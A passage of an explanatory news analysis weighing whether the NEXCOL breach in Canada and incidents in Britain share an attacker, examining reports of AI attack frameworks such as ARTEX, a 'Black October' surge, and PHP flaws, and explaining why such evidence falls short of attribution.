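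The closest thing to official confirmation is a ThreatRoundup headline from 1 December, which said the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had warned that AI attack frameworks were hitting agencies through familiar weaknesses. The story's web address mentions ARTEX. Even if attackers used ARTEX in both countries, that would not establish that the same attacker was responsible, because so many copies are in circulation.

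The dates are weak evidence of a connection too. Canada and Britain reported discoveries a day apart, but the NEXCOL intruders could have entered weeks or months earlier. Reuters reported at the time that AI-driven hacking had surged in recent weeks and that security specialists were using the name "Black October" for a series of major breaches attributed to AI tools. Unrelated attacks will often fall close together during such a surge.

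### Whether the attackers used a common flaw

Officials have not named a software flaw that connects NEXCOL with any of these incidents. The best-known candidates are the flaws in the programming language PHP that researchers used AI to find in October. Reuters reported that European governments took websites offline because of them. ThreatRoundup mentioned another web vulnerability, PHP2Shell, which attackers had exploited widely, but only as an example of the automated attacks that governments were warning about. Neither outlet reported that the NEXCOL intruders had used any of these flaws.

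To make that connection, investigators would have to show that NEXCOL was running the vulnerable software when the intruders entered and that its logs recorded an attack on the flaw. Even that would not prove that the same people were responsible in Canada and Britain, because many attackers may exploit a flaw once it is public. Matching attack servers, stolen accounts or custom-written software would be much stronger evidence, but neither government has published any.
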